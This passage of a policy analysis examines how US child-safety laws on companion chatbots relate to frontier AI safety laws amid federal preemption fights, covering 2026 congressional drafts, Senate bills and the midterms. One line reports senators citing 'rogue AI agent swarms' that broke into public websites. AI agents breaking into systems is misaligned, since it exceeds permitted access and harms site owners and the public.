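| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Laws on AI development, for three years | A duty on certain developers to address risks before releasing a model |
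| Blackburn and White House package, June | Some AI laws | The Kids Online Safety Act, rules on deepfakes, age verification |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Some state laws | Federal power to block a model in an imminent catastrophe |

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would separate companion laws from frontier laws by subject. Its preemption would affect SB 53, which regulates developers, but SB 243 would have a better chance of surviving because it regulates whoever offers the chatbot. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the draft would formally establish the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Congress would replace the state frontier laws with some federal supervision. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported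 that one safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's package is the clearest example of child safety as a substitute for frontier rules. Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) quotes a conservative leader with doubts about the compromise, who called it the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the "populist AI revolt". The remark suggests that visible protections for children were meant to make up for weaker regulation of AI companies. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) objected to the pairing itself and urged Congress to handle the subjects separately.

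The trade has not happened. By 24 June the talks were struggling, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and factions in the White House disagreed about how many laws to override. The House and Senate were also far apart on the Kids Online Safety Act, because the House version lacked the Senate's "duty of care", a requirement that platforms take reasonable steps against certain harms.

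Three months later, a very different draft from Senate negotiators offered frontier regulation in exchange for preemption. It would have let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters.

Anthropic's bill, which Politico published on 16 October, proposed a similar exchange with weaker federal oversight. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would not have needed a license. Safety advocates objected, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording will also matter to companion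 laws, because a clause about the safety of AI models could easily cover state rules on how a model talks to children.

### The same senators, two bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored both a frontier AI bill and a companion chatbot bill. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would create a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In October they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

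The chatbot bill moved much faster than the frontier bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 at the end of April 2026, Northwestern University's Medill news service reported. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, states that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking Senate leaders for a vote on the frontier bill.

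This comparison is useful because the two bills have the same sponsors, but they went to different committees. The GUARD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley leads a subcommittee that has spent much of this Congress on harms to children. The frontier bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, wanted a moratorium on state AI regulation. In August the Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It advanced four child-safety proposals in all at that meeting, including protections against AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

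Cruz and other Republican leaders do not want strict frontier rules, which is a simpler explanation than displacement for why the committee took up children's safety and not frontier models. They would have opposed such rules even with no chatbot bills on the calendar. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not smother American innovation, and Trump called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

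Hawley and Blumenthal had spent a year on children and chatbots, but they argued for the frontier bill on different grounds. When they wrote to Senate leaders, they based their case on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Several other bipartisan efforts appeared in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk.

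Chatbot bills have not become law either. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a framework for chatbot providers on children's safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

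In late June, the House overwhelmingly passed its own package on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026), but several senators called it "toothless". By mid-November, attention had moved to the annual defense bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a child-safety measure in the Senate's version that would help victims of sexual exploitation sue online platforms, rather than regulate chatbots.

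### Would an exemption protect frontier rules or isolate them?

An exemption for child-safety laws could protect frontier rules by making a preemption law harder to write. Legislators would have to define child safety, and a state could combine frontier duties and child protection in one statute and argue that the exemption covers both. But HB 286 shows that the White House can oppose such a bill before it passes, even if a court would later accept the argument.

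The exemption is more likely to leave frontier rules isolated. Parents who fight preemption to save SB 243 help SB 53 only as long as the same bill threatens both. During the talks over Blackburn's package, one advocate who met White House officials said that child-safety groups would support a deal only if strong federal rules replaced the state child-safety laws it overrode. That condition does not mention frontier laws, so a deal could meet it and still override SB 53.

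Frontier laws therefore benefit as long as the exemption is vague and its supporters distrust it, because child-safety groups that doubt the administration's promises have to oppose preemption in general. Their opposition is probably the biggest help companion laws have given frontier rules so far, but a carefully written federal bill could end it.

If bereaved parents stopped opposing federal preemption, some groups would keep fighting it. Encode and the Future of Life Institute work on both companion chatbots and frontier AI, and state legislators of both parties tend to resent any federal limit on their powers. But the parents have had an influence in these debates that specialists in catastrophic risk have not, and losing their opposition to preemption would be a serious loss for supporters of frontier bills.

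### After the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most respondents to an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. The poll doesn't show which concerns influenced them, because a voter angry about electricity prices, a parent worried about chatbots and someone afraid of losing control of AI could all have given the same answer.

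The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, but it can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. The GUARD Act's unanimous committee vote suggests a chatbot bill could reach those numbers. No frontier bill has had comparable support in Congress.

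Democratic leaders also haven't settled how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A single committee would put chatbots and frontier models before the same members and staff, so work on one could more easily advance the other or displace it from the agenda.

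States may act sooner, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and every frontier law so far has come from a state they controlled. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia and Iowa, where companion laws start in 2027. The new attorneys general could gain experience with AI cases even if their legislatures never pass a frontier bill.

Litigation may connect companion chatbots and frontier AI faster than legislation. Florida, which has neither a companion chatbot law nor a frontier AI law, sued OpenAI in June 2026. By September the state was trying to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, which is a frontier remedy.

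### What future votes could show

No legislator appears to have said publicly that a companion law persuaded them to support a frontier bill, or that it made one unnecessary. The evidence is circumstantial. The overlap in sponsors shows only that the same people can pursue both subjects, and Adam's Law, a chatbot law, seems to have taken its audit language from SB 1047, a frontier bill. New York's turn toward chatbots in 2026 is weak evidence that chatbot bills displaced frontier bills, because the state had already passed the RAISE Act.

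Vote totals don't show whether supporting one type of bill, chatbot or frontier, made a legislator more likely to support the other, because nearly everyone votes yes. Illinois's House approved a frontier bill 110 to 0, Utah's House approved a chatbot bill 68 to 1, and California's Senate approved Adam's Law 39 to 0. More important decisions happen earlier, when a leader sets a bill aside or a committee chair declines to schedule it.

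State legislative sessions over the next two years should offer a better comparison. Six states that Democrats controlled in 2026 have a companion law but no frontier law. Other Democratic-controlled states, such as Massachusetts and New Jersey, have neither. If companion laws make frontier laws easier to pass, the six should pass them more often than similar states with neither law, and the bills' sponsors should cite the companion law or rely on the people who enforce it. A frontier law in Georgia, Idaho, Iowa or Nebraska would be stronger evidence, because Democratic control would not explain it.

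If companion laws substitute for frontier laws, frontier bills should stall more often in the six states than elsewhere, and legislative leaders should explain that they have already dealt with AI. Companies might also support a chatbot bill and oppose a frontier bill in the same session. If the two kinds of law are largely unrelated, the passage of frontier laws should continue to depend on state size, party control and news about the models, regardless of whether a state has a companion law. With so few states in each group, a difference of one or two laws would be weak evidence.

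A vote in Congress could be more revealing than any of these. Suppose a bill clearly preserved every state's child-safety laws but overrode SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. If child-safety groups still opposed it and it failed, that would be good evidence that their campaign protects frontier rules. If they accepted it and it passed, the exemption for child-safety laws would have helped remove the only binding frontier laws in the country.
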